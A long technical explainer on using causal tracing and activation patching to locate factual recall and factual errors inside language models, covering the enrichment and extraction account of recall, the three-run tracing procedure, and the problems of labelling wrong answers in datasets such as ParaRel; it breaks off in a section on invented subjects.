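# Causal tracing of factual errors in language models: methods and reproducibility

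## How a language model recalls a fact and where recall can fail

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a particular answer. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces some of the numbers it computes along the way, and measures how much the answer changes. If replacing one part's output changes the answer a lot, that part may be where the answer comes from. Researchers first used the method on correct answers. Wrong answers are harder to trace because a model can arrive at one in several ways that can't be distinguished from its output alone.

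A factual error is an answer that contradicts established fact. Many papers call it a non-factual hallucination. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from an unfaithful answer, which departs from a text that the user supplied. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between "factuality" and "faithfulness". In an example of unfaithfulness from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. A faithful summary can still contain a factual error if the article itself is mistaken. The distinction matters for tracing because it affects where to look for the source of an error. An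 answer about a supplied text can come straight from the prompt, but without such a text the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights.

### From prompt to next word

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a close variant of the paper's running example, states the subject and relation, and the model should supply the object.

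The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which take a text and return a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and OpenAI's GPT-2 models, released in 2019, use about 50,000 of them. A name is often split into several tokens, as when "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The subject of a fact therefore often spans several positions, and the last of these matters most in the discussion below. The object can also be split, so a study that checks only the next token may score just "Wash" when the answer is "Washington".

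The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2). At each token position, layer l performs the update

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part and m(l) is the output of its feed-forward part, the MLP. Each layer adds to the vector and never overwrites it, which is why researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Any of these vectors, computed at one layer and one position during a run, is an activation.

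Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the vector at the current position. Because a head cannot use later tokens, the vector at the end of "Space Needle" in the example is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for the city, the architect or the height.

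The MLP works on one position at a time:

m(l) = W_proj σ(W_fc γ(a(l) + h(l−1)))

Here γ rescales the input, W_fc and W_proj are matrices of learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. A common interpretation is that the MLP acts as a memory, in which W_fc detects patterns in the input and W_proj outputs what training has associated with them. Some models, such as GPT-J, compute attention and the MLP in parallel, so a(l) is not part of the MLP's input. In these models, intervening on a layer's attention output does not change the output of the MLP in the same layer.

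After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here the one for "of", by an output matrix E with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, or logit, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If recall has worked, "Seattle" has the highest probability.

The logit lens applies this last step early, to an activation z from inside the model. It computes softmax(E · LayerNorm(z)), where LayerNorm is the model's own rescaling step, and so ranks the vocabulary by how close z already is to predicting each word. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied it to GPT-2 at layer 40, at the end of the subject "Iron Man", and found Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, armor and Stark near the top.

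When "Seattle" ranks low at some layer, the information may be missing, or present in a form that the output matrix does not pick up, so a low rank is weaker evidence than a high one. Geva and colleagues treat the logit lens as an approximation that is least accurate in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that layers may represent the same feature in different ways.

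### Enrichment and extraction

Meng and colleagues traced correct answers in GPT-2 XL and proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues examined this process in more detail, testing each model only on prompts it answered correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J).

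They mainly used attention knockout to stop the final position from drawing on chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Blocking the subject's positions in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining positions, which carry the relation, in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The final position thus receives the relation first and the subject information afterwards.

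To see what the subject's vector contains by then, they took its top 50 tokens under the logit lens and measured the share that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above its level at other positions. It fell by about 88% when they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs, but by less than 30% when they did the same to attention. In this process, called enrichment, early MLPs add many kinds of attributes to the vector at the subject's last token before the model has processed a request for any particular one.

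Extraction picks out the attribute that the prompt asks for. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the top logit-lens token of at least one attention output at the final position was already the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In the subject's own vector, the same token ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads were not just passing on a finished answer. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers fed later attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject's vectors, the extraction rate fell by up to half. In 30% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39% of GPT-J's, a head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute. Attention therefore seems to hold some factual knowledge itself, rather than only copying what the MLPs store.

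Geva and colleagues divide recall into three steps, which are enrichment, the arrival of the relation, and extraction. Yu and colleagues include only enrichment and extraction, and most of the work on errors builds on this two-step version.

This account is a good working hypothesis, but it has gaps. Nearly a third of GPT-2's correct answers showed no extraction by attention. The evidence also comes from two GPT models, and Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that the account does not hold for every model. They compared 17 models using 100 correctly recalled facts. GPT and LLaMA models showed the expected early MLP effect at the subject's last token, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, early attention contributed more. Their methods did not fully agree on the role of attention. Restoring those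 attention outputs had a large effect and severing them had little, while a third test, which set the outputs to zero, supported the first result. Anyone who studies errors in a Qwen model should establish how that model recalls facts correctly before deciding which part has failed.

### Where recall can fail

Suppose that a model completes the prompt about the Space Needle with "Portland" instead of "Seattle". Enrichment may have failed. In that case, the early MLPs added little information about the Space Needle, so the later heads had no suitable attribute to select, and the model produced a city name that fits only the relation. Alternatively, extraction may have failed, in which case "Seattle" was among the attributes at the subject's last token, but the heads promoted another answer. Yu and colleagues classified errors in three models this way, and they associate enrichment errors with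 little-known subjects and often nonsensical answers. In extraction errors, the subject is often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

Dividing errors into enrichment and extraction failures leaves out a third possibility. If the relation doesn't properly reach the final position, the heads may select a true attribute of the Space Needle other than the one requested, such as the state it is in. A study with only two categories will count this as an extraction failure, although the heads that read the subject may be working normally. The two categories are also not independent, because poor enrichment leaves attention less information to extract. Yu and colleagues found that attention failed to separate the right answer from competing answers in both kinds of error. Weak attention output in a trace therefore doesn't prove that the error began in attention.

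Behavioural evidence suggests that a model can make an enrichment error on a fact it has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since success on either of two tasks was enough for "encoded" while "known" required all four questions. However, reasoning before the answer recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, which would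 be unlikely if the models had never learned them.

Calderon and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so their recall failures do not correspond to extraction errors. A model may store a fact in its weights but fail to recall it during enrichment because the prompt's wording does not trigger it. A trace covers one model on one prompt, so only testing other prompts can show whether the fact is missing from the weights.

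### Why intervene

One way to look for "Seattle" inside the model with less computation is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, in this case the city. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the city, but the model may not use it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that information can be present by coincidence, and that it is hard to distinguish what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, a 2020 test of the method, probes did considerably better than chance even on a property that was random noise with respect to the model's task. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes probes as a way to show how extractable a property is, and causal methods as a way to investigate whether the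 model uses it. This distinction is especially important for studying errors, because a probe may find the right city in a model that goes on to name the wrong one.

An intervention changes the activation itself and lets the rest of the model run. The theory behind it comes from medicine and the social sciences. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through aspirin, which is called the mediator. Comparing treated with untreated patients measures only the combined effect.

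Vig and colleagues applied the idea to language models, with a single neuron or attention head in place of aspirin. In their example, the model is given the prompt "The nurse said that" and assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They measured how much of that change passes through one neuron by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

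Y(x, z) is the outcome when the treatment is x (1 if applied, 0 if not) and the mediator has the value z. Z(x) is the value the mediator takes on its own under x. These quantities define three effects.

| Effect | Definition | With the drug | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)) | Give the drug and let aspirin use follow | Change "nurse" to "man" |
| Direct | Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0)) | Give the drug, hold aspirin at its untreated level | Change the word, hold the neuron at its "nurse" value |
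| Indirect | Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)) | Withhold the drug, give the aspirin that the patient would have taken with it | Keep "nurse", set the neuron to its "man" value |

Vig and colleagues divide each difference by the starting value, so their total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. In tracing a fact, the two conditions are an intact prompt and a damaged one, and the mediator is a site, meaning one component at one layer and one token position.

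A researcher can run a model on the same prompt as often as needed, with any activation set to any value, and so measure all three effects directly for each prompt. This is impossible with a patient, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same moment.

Direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear systems, and a transformer is not linear. Pearl imagines a drug that works only together with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The treated patient recovers, so there is a total effect. But the direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and if aspirin does nothing without the drug, the indirect effect is zero too. In the gender-bias experiments, the two effects did add up to roughly the total, which Vig and colleagues found surprising. This isn't guaranteed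 for facts, and the answer may still depend on a site that shows no effect when patched alone.

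## The three-run procedure for tracing a correct answer

In 2022, Meng and colleagues turned the idea of an indirect effect into a procedure for finding where a model recalls a fact. They ran the model once on an intact prompt, and again after adding noise that hid the subject, which made the correct answer much less likely. They then repeated the noisy run with one activation restored to its value from the intact run. If the correct answer became likely again, that activation carried enough information to restore it.

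### The three runs

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". Let o be the answer's first token, including the space before it. The procedure has three steps.

1. Clean run. Run the model on the intact prompt. Save the residual-stream vector h(l), the attention output a(l) and the MLP output m(l) at every layer and token position, and record the answer's probability, P[o].
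2. Corrupted run. Add Gaussian noise to the embedding of every subject token, then let the model finish normally. Record the new probability, P*[o].
3. Corrupted run with restoration. Repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but at one layer and one token position replace the activation with its saved clean value. Let all later computation continue from there, and record P*,restored[o].

The total effect and the indirect effect are then

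TE = P[o] − P*[o]

IE = P*,restored[o] − P*[o]

Repeating the restoration at every layer and position gives a grid of indirect effects, usually drawn as a heat map. The prompt above has seven tokens and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so one grid takes 336 restored runs for each noise draw.

The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings over a sample of text. Meng and colleagues write this as N(0; ν) with ν = 3σ, but a programmer could misread ν as a variance. In the tutorial *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, Arora (2023) rebuilds the procedure with the software library pyvene and multiplies standard normal noise by about 0.135 for GPT-2 XL. Other multiples of σ are possible, but noise with a standard deviation of only σ does too little damage for the indirect effects to stand out. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with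 ten noise draws per prompt. Their released code, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, includes a tracing notebook and supports GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

In Arora's run, which used a single draw of noise, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 97.6% to 2.6%. The most likely tokens were "Los" and "San", followed by "Seattle", "Toronto" and "Chicago". The model still predicted cities because the noise had left the words "is in downtown" intact. A trace made this way is therefore good at finding parts of the model that handle the subject's identity, but it can miss parts that only process the relation.

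The invented figures below show the calculation for two facts, with the same layer restored at the last subject token each time. Each probability is an average over ten noise draws.

| | Fact A | Fact B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, P[o] | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted run, P*[o] | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Restored run, P*,restored[o] | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Total effect | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.325 |
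| Indirect effect | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Indirect effect ÷ total effect | 50% | 33% | 42% |

The average total effect is 0.325 and the average indirect effect (AIE) is 0.15. Fact A contributes most of both because its answer started with a higher probability. Some later studies instead report the ratio in the last row, which gives each fact equal weight. Averaging the two ratios gives 42%, but dividing the AIE by the average total effect gives 46%, so a study should state which method it used.

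### The GPT-2 XL experiment

Meng and colleagues wanted facts that GPT-2 XL already got right. They took facts and prompt templates from CounterFact, a dataset they had built for testing changes to a model's knowledge, and had the model continue each prompt, always choosing the most likely token. They kept a text if the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word, and used everything before the object as the prompt. Some prompts could therefore include a few words generated by the model. They sampled 1,000 of these texts.

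The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, and the paper reports an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Two places in the model stood out, at the last token of the subject and at the last token of the prompt.

| What they restored | Token position | Layer | AIE, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
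| Ten consecutive MLP outputs | Last subject token | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last subject token | Not given | 1.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last prompt token | Centred on 32 | About 8.0 |

The last figure is the restored score of 16.5% in the paper's appendix minus the corrupted score. For the first row, the same subtraction gives only about 6.5 points, not 8.7, because the appendix lists a restored score of 15.0% at layer 15. This discrepancy matters when comparing a new trace with the original.

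The late site, at the end of the prompt, is expected because restoring the final vector there fully restores the clean answer. The early site, at the last subject token, was the new finding. Its position in the middle layers makes sense if recall builds up gradually. Restoring that token's embedding brings back only a fragment of the name, such as the "le" of "Needle". By the middle layers, the vector also holds information from the rest of the name and from the MLPs below. Restoring it in the upper layers is too late, because attention has already copied information from the noisy vector to the end of the prompt.

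Restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so the table shows groups of ten layers. For a result plotted at layer l, the group runs from l−4 to l+5 and is cut short at the ends of the model. Arora's code uses l−5 to l+4, so the same ten layers appear one layer later in its plots. With groups this wide, a peak at layer 17 points to a region of the model rather than a single MLP. The MLP figure is not a share of the 8.7 points in the first row, because a residual-stream vector contains everything added up to that layer and the MLP figure covers only ten MLP outputs.

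The averages don't show how much the results vary between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best group of MLP outputs separately for each prompt, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Part of that gain comes from picking the highest of many values, but the best location did differ between facts. The decisive token was "Windows" for the developer of "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". Tracing only the last subject token will miss such cases.

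### Severing the MLPs

Restoring a residual-stream vector also changes everything computed from it. If restoring layer 5 at the last subject token makes the model answer "Seattle" again, the vector may already contain the city, or it may only identify the Space Needle clearly enough for later MLPs to supply the city. Meng and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by blocking the MLPs' response to the restored vector.

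They saved the MLP outputs at that token from the corrupted run, then restored the clean vector as before while holding those outputs at their corrupted values. The restored information could still travel up the residual stream and through attention, but it could no longer change the MLP outputs at that token. Any drop in the indirect effect measures how much of the effect had depended on those MLPs.

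With the MLPs severed, restoring the vector in the lowest layers no longer had an effect. In higher layers the effect was almost unchanged, so restoring the vector there could bring back the answer without the MLPs. Severing attention in the same way produced no comparable transition. This supports the proposal that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact at the last subject token. Severing the MLPs shows that the effect of restoring a lower layer depends on them, whereas restoring their outputs shows only that those outputs can help bring back the answer.

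However, the test may exaggerate the MLPs' importance. The model computed the frozen MLP outputs from a noisy subject, so they may not only lack the right information but also push the answer towards another city.

Severing is also less reliable for attention. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the indirect effects were most concentrated. In GPT-2 XL, this reduced the AIE by 70% for the MLP and 31% for attention. In a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, the reductions were 84% and roughly zero, even though restoring early attention outputs in that model had a large effect. They suggest that information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. If so, a small drop after severing attention is weak evidence that attention does not matter.

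### What the procedure cannot show

All 1,000 prompts had passed a filter for correct answers. The procedure measures how well restoring a clean activation brings back the answer that the model gives to the intact prompt. If that answer is wrong, restoring clean activations will bring back the error. A trace of correct recall can suggest where to look for a fault, but it can't test that suggestion because it contains no failures.

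The procedure also tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, which is different from whether the model needs that activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" in response to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

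Restoring the head's output alone does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output brings back the answer, so a researcher who stopped there would find the neuron and miss the head. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether each component is necessary. It reveals both the head and the neuron, because damaging either one destroys the answer.

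The restored vector at layer 15 carries the results of all the clean computation that led to it, just as the neuron's restored output in the example reflects the clean output of the head below it. The peak at layer 15 therefore shows that enough information has gathered at the last subject token by that layer, and that the rest of the model can still use it. It does not show that layer 15 retrieved the fact or that the weights of nearby MLPs store it. Meng and colleagues tested the storage claim separately by editing those weights.

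Tests of necessity have the opposite weakness. If either of two parts can supply "Seattle", damaging only one leaves the answer in place, so neither looks necessary, even though restoring either one recovers the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this problem overdetermination and warns that interventions can systematically miss causes that duplicate one another. Real models have such duplicates. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when another head is disabled. They cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which made the disabled head appear less than a third as important as it was.

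*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also points out that one site can affect a second, and the second can affect the answer, without the first affecting the answer. A path through the model therefore needs its own test and cannot be inferred from separate peaks on a heat map.

### Later models and architectures

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019, so its layer numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The general pattern has held up better, since Meng and colleagues also found it in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although effects peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token had a more visible effect than in GPT-2.

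Later researchers traced larger and multilingual models. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traces facts about cities in Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27b and Aya-23-35B. All four had one site at the subject in the middle layers and another later on, in similar layers regardless of language. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) also found the early MLP site, but both MLPs and attention mattered at the late site. In mT5, which has a separate encoder for reading the prompt, the early site extended through all the encoder's layers.

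Each layer of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, contains several MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Restoring the whole layer's output cannot show which expert supplied the fact. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the contributions of selected experts with those of other active experts in the same layer.

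Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, put the pattern to a harder test by tracing 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, which has no separate attention and MLP parts and passes information along the text through a running state. They corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé, because Gaussian noise can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. They found both the early and late sites, but not the division of roles between components seen in transformers. No component acted strongly at the early site alone, as MLPs do in transformers, and severing any of the three paths they tested at the last subject token weakened the effect in the lower layers.

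*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced LLaDA and Dream, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. These models read in both directions, so the vector at the end of the subject can depend on words that come after it. Park and Jo kept the Gaussian noise of three standard deviations, added eight blanks to each prompt, and measured the answer's probability at the first blank in a single pass. They found the same early MLP site as in the matched next-token models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

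Restoring the site had a weaker effect in the diffusion models. Among the third of facts that each model answered most confidently, restoration at the peak recovered an average of 31% of the lost probability in LLaDA and 86% in Llama. The gap remained when Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities, so differences in confidence did not explain it. They also removed MLP outputs from the clean run of each diffusion model, ten layers at a time. The layers that hurt the answer most when removed were largely those that helped most when restored, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. Tests of both sufficiency and necessity therefore support the early site in these two models.

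The evidence on Qwen is less settled. Park and Jo found that early attention mattered less than the MLPs in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Choe and colleagues ranked attention above the MLPs in their main results, which used the 1.5-billion-parameter version. When they also traced Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, both components contributed. Both studies found that early attention matters more in Qwen than in Llama, but they differ on whether it matters more than the MLPs.

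## Selecting and labelling the wrong answers

Before tracing errors, a researcher needs a set of prompts and a rule for deciding which answers are wrong. Correct answers are fairly easy to collect because each one matches an answer in the dataset. The answers that don't match include real errors, but also synonyms, refusals, unfinished words and true answers where the dataset is wrong. If the researcher traces all of these together, the average result may not describe any one type.

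### The ParaRel error set

Yu and colleagues took their prompts from ParaRel, a dataset for testing whether models answer consistently when the wording changes. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, which combines facts from a knowledge base with an average of 8.6 hand-checked templates per relation. For example, a model should complete both "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" with "Showtime".

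The published version of Yu and colleagues' paper, whose labelling rule differs from the first version's, describes four steps.

1. Keep only many-to-one relations, in which each subject has a single object, and only objects that begin with a capital letter. This leaves about 80,000 prompts.
2. Run the model on each prompt and take the most likely next token among those that are alphabetic and begin with a capital.
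3. Count the answer as correct if this token is a prefix of the recorded object, and as an error if it is not.
4. Discard the prompt if none of the model's 50 most likely tokens is capitalised.

| Model | Prompts kept | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (chat version) | 50,682 | 25,478 | 49.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 41,387 | 31,110 | 24.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 32,477 | 23,831 | 26.6% |

The last step removed about 37% of the prompts for Llama-2 and 59% for GPT-J, so the three accuracies come from different sets of prompts. A fair comparison between models would use only the prompts that remained for every model.

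The prompts also cover far fewer than 80,000 facts. The paper's appendix lists 12 relations with 9,543 entries in total, which would give about 80,000 prompts if each entry appeared in eight or nine wordings. A fact the model gets wrong can therefore produce several wrong answers, so a study should calculate its margins of error over facts, not prompts.

The second step can record an answer that the model would not have written. If the model's most likely next word is "a" and "Paris" ranks fortieth, the step still records "Paris" unless another capitalised token ranks higher. Elazar and colleagues used a narrower rule that considered only the objects recorded for the relation. That excludes dates and stray words, but it makes the task easier and forces a choice even when the model may have no answer.

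### Answers that the rule mislabels

The first three examples below come from Yu and colleagues' own sample of Llama-2 errors, with the spelling unchanged. The last three are constructed.

| Prompt | Recorded answer | Model's token | Label | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladmir Nabokov was born in | Germany | Russia | Error | Nabokov was born in St Petersburg, so the record is wrong |
| Korrespodent is formed in | Ukraine | April | Error | The wording also allows a date |
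| Asprey's headquarters are in | London | New | Error | The token could begin "New York", but also "New Bond Street", Asprey's long-time London address |
| The Kinderdijk windmills are in | Netherlands | Holland | Error | An alias for the same country |
| The capital of India is | New Delhi | New | Correct | The model might continue with "York" |
| Leonardo da Vinci was born in | Italy | I | Correct | The model might continue with "don't know" |

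The appendix also gives "glove" and "protein" as true answers, although the first step should have removed lower-case objects. If the comparison is case-sensitive, no capitalised token can match them, so every answer to those prompts counts as an error.

Some of the problems come from ParaRel itself. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) reports 647 duplicates among the 23,097 entries in ParaRel's 31 many-to-one relations. For instance, the dataset lists both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, so a model that names either one is marked wrong on the other entry. Nearly half of the duplicates are in one relation, official language, which Yu and colleagues do not list. The 12 relations they do list contain 122 duplicates among about 8,200 entries, so duplicates alone would not change their results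 much.

Overlapping answers are more common. In 12 of the 30 relations that Hagström and colleagues kept, the possible answers include pairs such as Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that correctly names the country can be marked wrong because the dataset records the city. In nine relations, the object overlaps with the subject in more than a fifth of the entries, as in "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia". A model can answer these by copying from the subject, so a correct answer is little evidence of recall.

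Many errors also depend on the wording of the prompt. In Elazar and colleagues' tests, BERT-large chose the right object for 48.1% of facts with the standard template for each relation, but at least one template produced the right answer for 65.7%.

### Different processes behind similar answers

Even perfect labels would not show how the model reached an answer. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) collects prompts for four ways of producing an answer in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, then traces each group separately.

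The researchers looked for three shortcuts: the answer might overlap with the subject's name, the model might associate the name with a country or city, or the model might give the same answer when "he" or "it" replaced the subject. They also used Wikipedia page views in 2019, with a threshold of 1,000, to estimate whether a model was likely to have memorised a fact.

| Group | How they chose the prompts | Causal trace in GPT-2 XL |
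|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Popular real subjects; correct answer among the top three for at least five wordings; no shortcut found | Clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token |
| Heuristics | Invented subjects; same answer among the top three for at least five wordings; exactly one shortcut found | No decisive site |
| Guesswork | Obscure real subjects; answer of the right type among the top three for only one wording | Strongest in late layers at the last prompt token |
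| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | Strongest in late layers at the last prompt token; no important role for MLPs at the last subject token |

They then pooled 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts. The average trace again peaked in the middle-layer MLPs, as Meng and colleagues had reported, although two-thirds of the prompts came from groups without a clear peak there. An average over a mixed set can therefore look like evidence of recall even when recall explains only a minority of the answers.

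This distinction matters even more for errors. Only answers in the exact-recall group had to be correct, and the guesses include plain mistakes such as "Russia" for the origin of the Berlin record label Sonar Kollektiv. A set like Yu and colleagues' probably contains guesses and shortcuts alongside failures to recall learned facts. Their division into enrichment and extraction errors does not separate these cases, because it depends only on how highly the right answer ranks inside the model.

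Besides the process behind the answer, the four groups differ in their subjects, which range from famous to invented, and in the probability of their answers. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability answers, effects at the last prompt token grew, so some of the contrast between groups may reflect the model's confidence. The exact-recall group for GPT-2 XL also covers only 191 facts, and the sorting inherits some labelling problems. For example, "England" is classed as a guess about the origin of Haydn Bendall, whose recorded origin is Essex.

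Sets of correct answers need the same scrutiny. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and found possible shortcuts in 510 and likely exact recall in only about 478. Eight prompts contained the word "not". One of these ended "is not the language of the", and "French" counted as correct.

### Labels based on repeated answers

A single answer can't show whether an error is stable or a guess that the model would change on the next attempt. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a search for neurons associated with hallucination, therefore sampled ten answers to each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. It kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten incorrect ones, and did not count refusals as incorrect. A replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), also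 took ten samples and excluded questions with mixed results, but counted refusals as incorrect. A question that the model declined to answer all ten times would therefore count as a hallucination in the second study but not in the first.

Ten wrong answers in a row are limited evidence that a model doesn't know a fact. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly each time will still get all ten wrong about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The ten answers may also all be different, which suggests guessing. A study that traces one specific wrong answer should require the model to repeat that answer.

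Repeated sampling also doesn't correct mistakes in the dataset, and can make them a larger share of the selected errors. If the dataset gives the wrong birthplace for Nabokov, a model that reliably says he was born in Russia will be marked wrong ten times out of ten. The strict filter then keeps that prompt while discarding many real but unstable errors. Discarding prompts with mixed results also limits the conclusions to those the model consistently answers correctly or incorrectly. Keeping the mixed cases as a third group would show whether their traces fall between those of the other two.

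Rewording a question can reveal knowledge that repeated sampling misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. They treated the knowledge as accessible if any version produced the right answer. They divided the remaining questions by whether the model ever expressed uncertainty.

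Far fewer wrong answers were labelled as confident errors that no rewording corrected when the model was allowed to say "I don't know". Without that option, such errors made up 36% of the initially wrong answers, and the uncertain group made up 2%. When one of the instructions allowed the model to admit uncertainty, these shares were 4% and 32%. The share that some rewording corrected barely changed, from 62% to 64%.

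About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. Agreement with the labels from the full set was about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. More paraphrases can only move questions into the accessible group, because one correct answer qualifies a question, even if it is a lucky guess.

*Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) uses a stricter test. It samples five answers to each question, sorts the questions by whether none, one to three, or at least four answers are correct, and treats only the last group as known facts. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) also starts by checking whether the model knows the answer, then changes the prompt setting to induce errors. These errors are the best candidates for studying extraction because there is good evidence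 that the model has stored the fact. However, an error induced by an altered prompt may work differently from one that occurs without it.

### Invented subjects

Inventing the subject of a question is the closest thing to a guarantee that the model has never stored the answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses invented subjects in SyntHal, a dataset with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. One question asks for the chief executive of "Dalete Systems".

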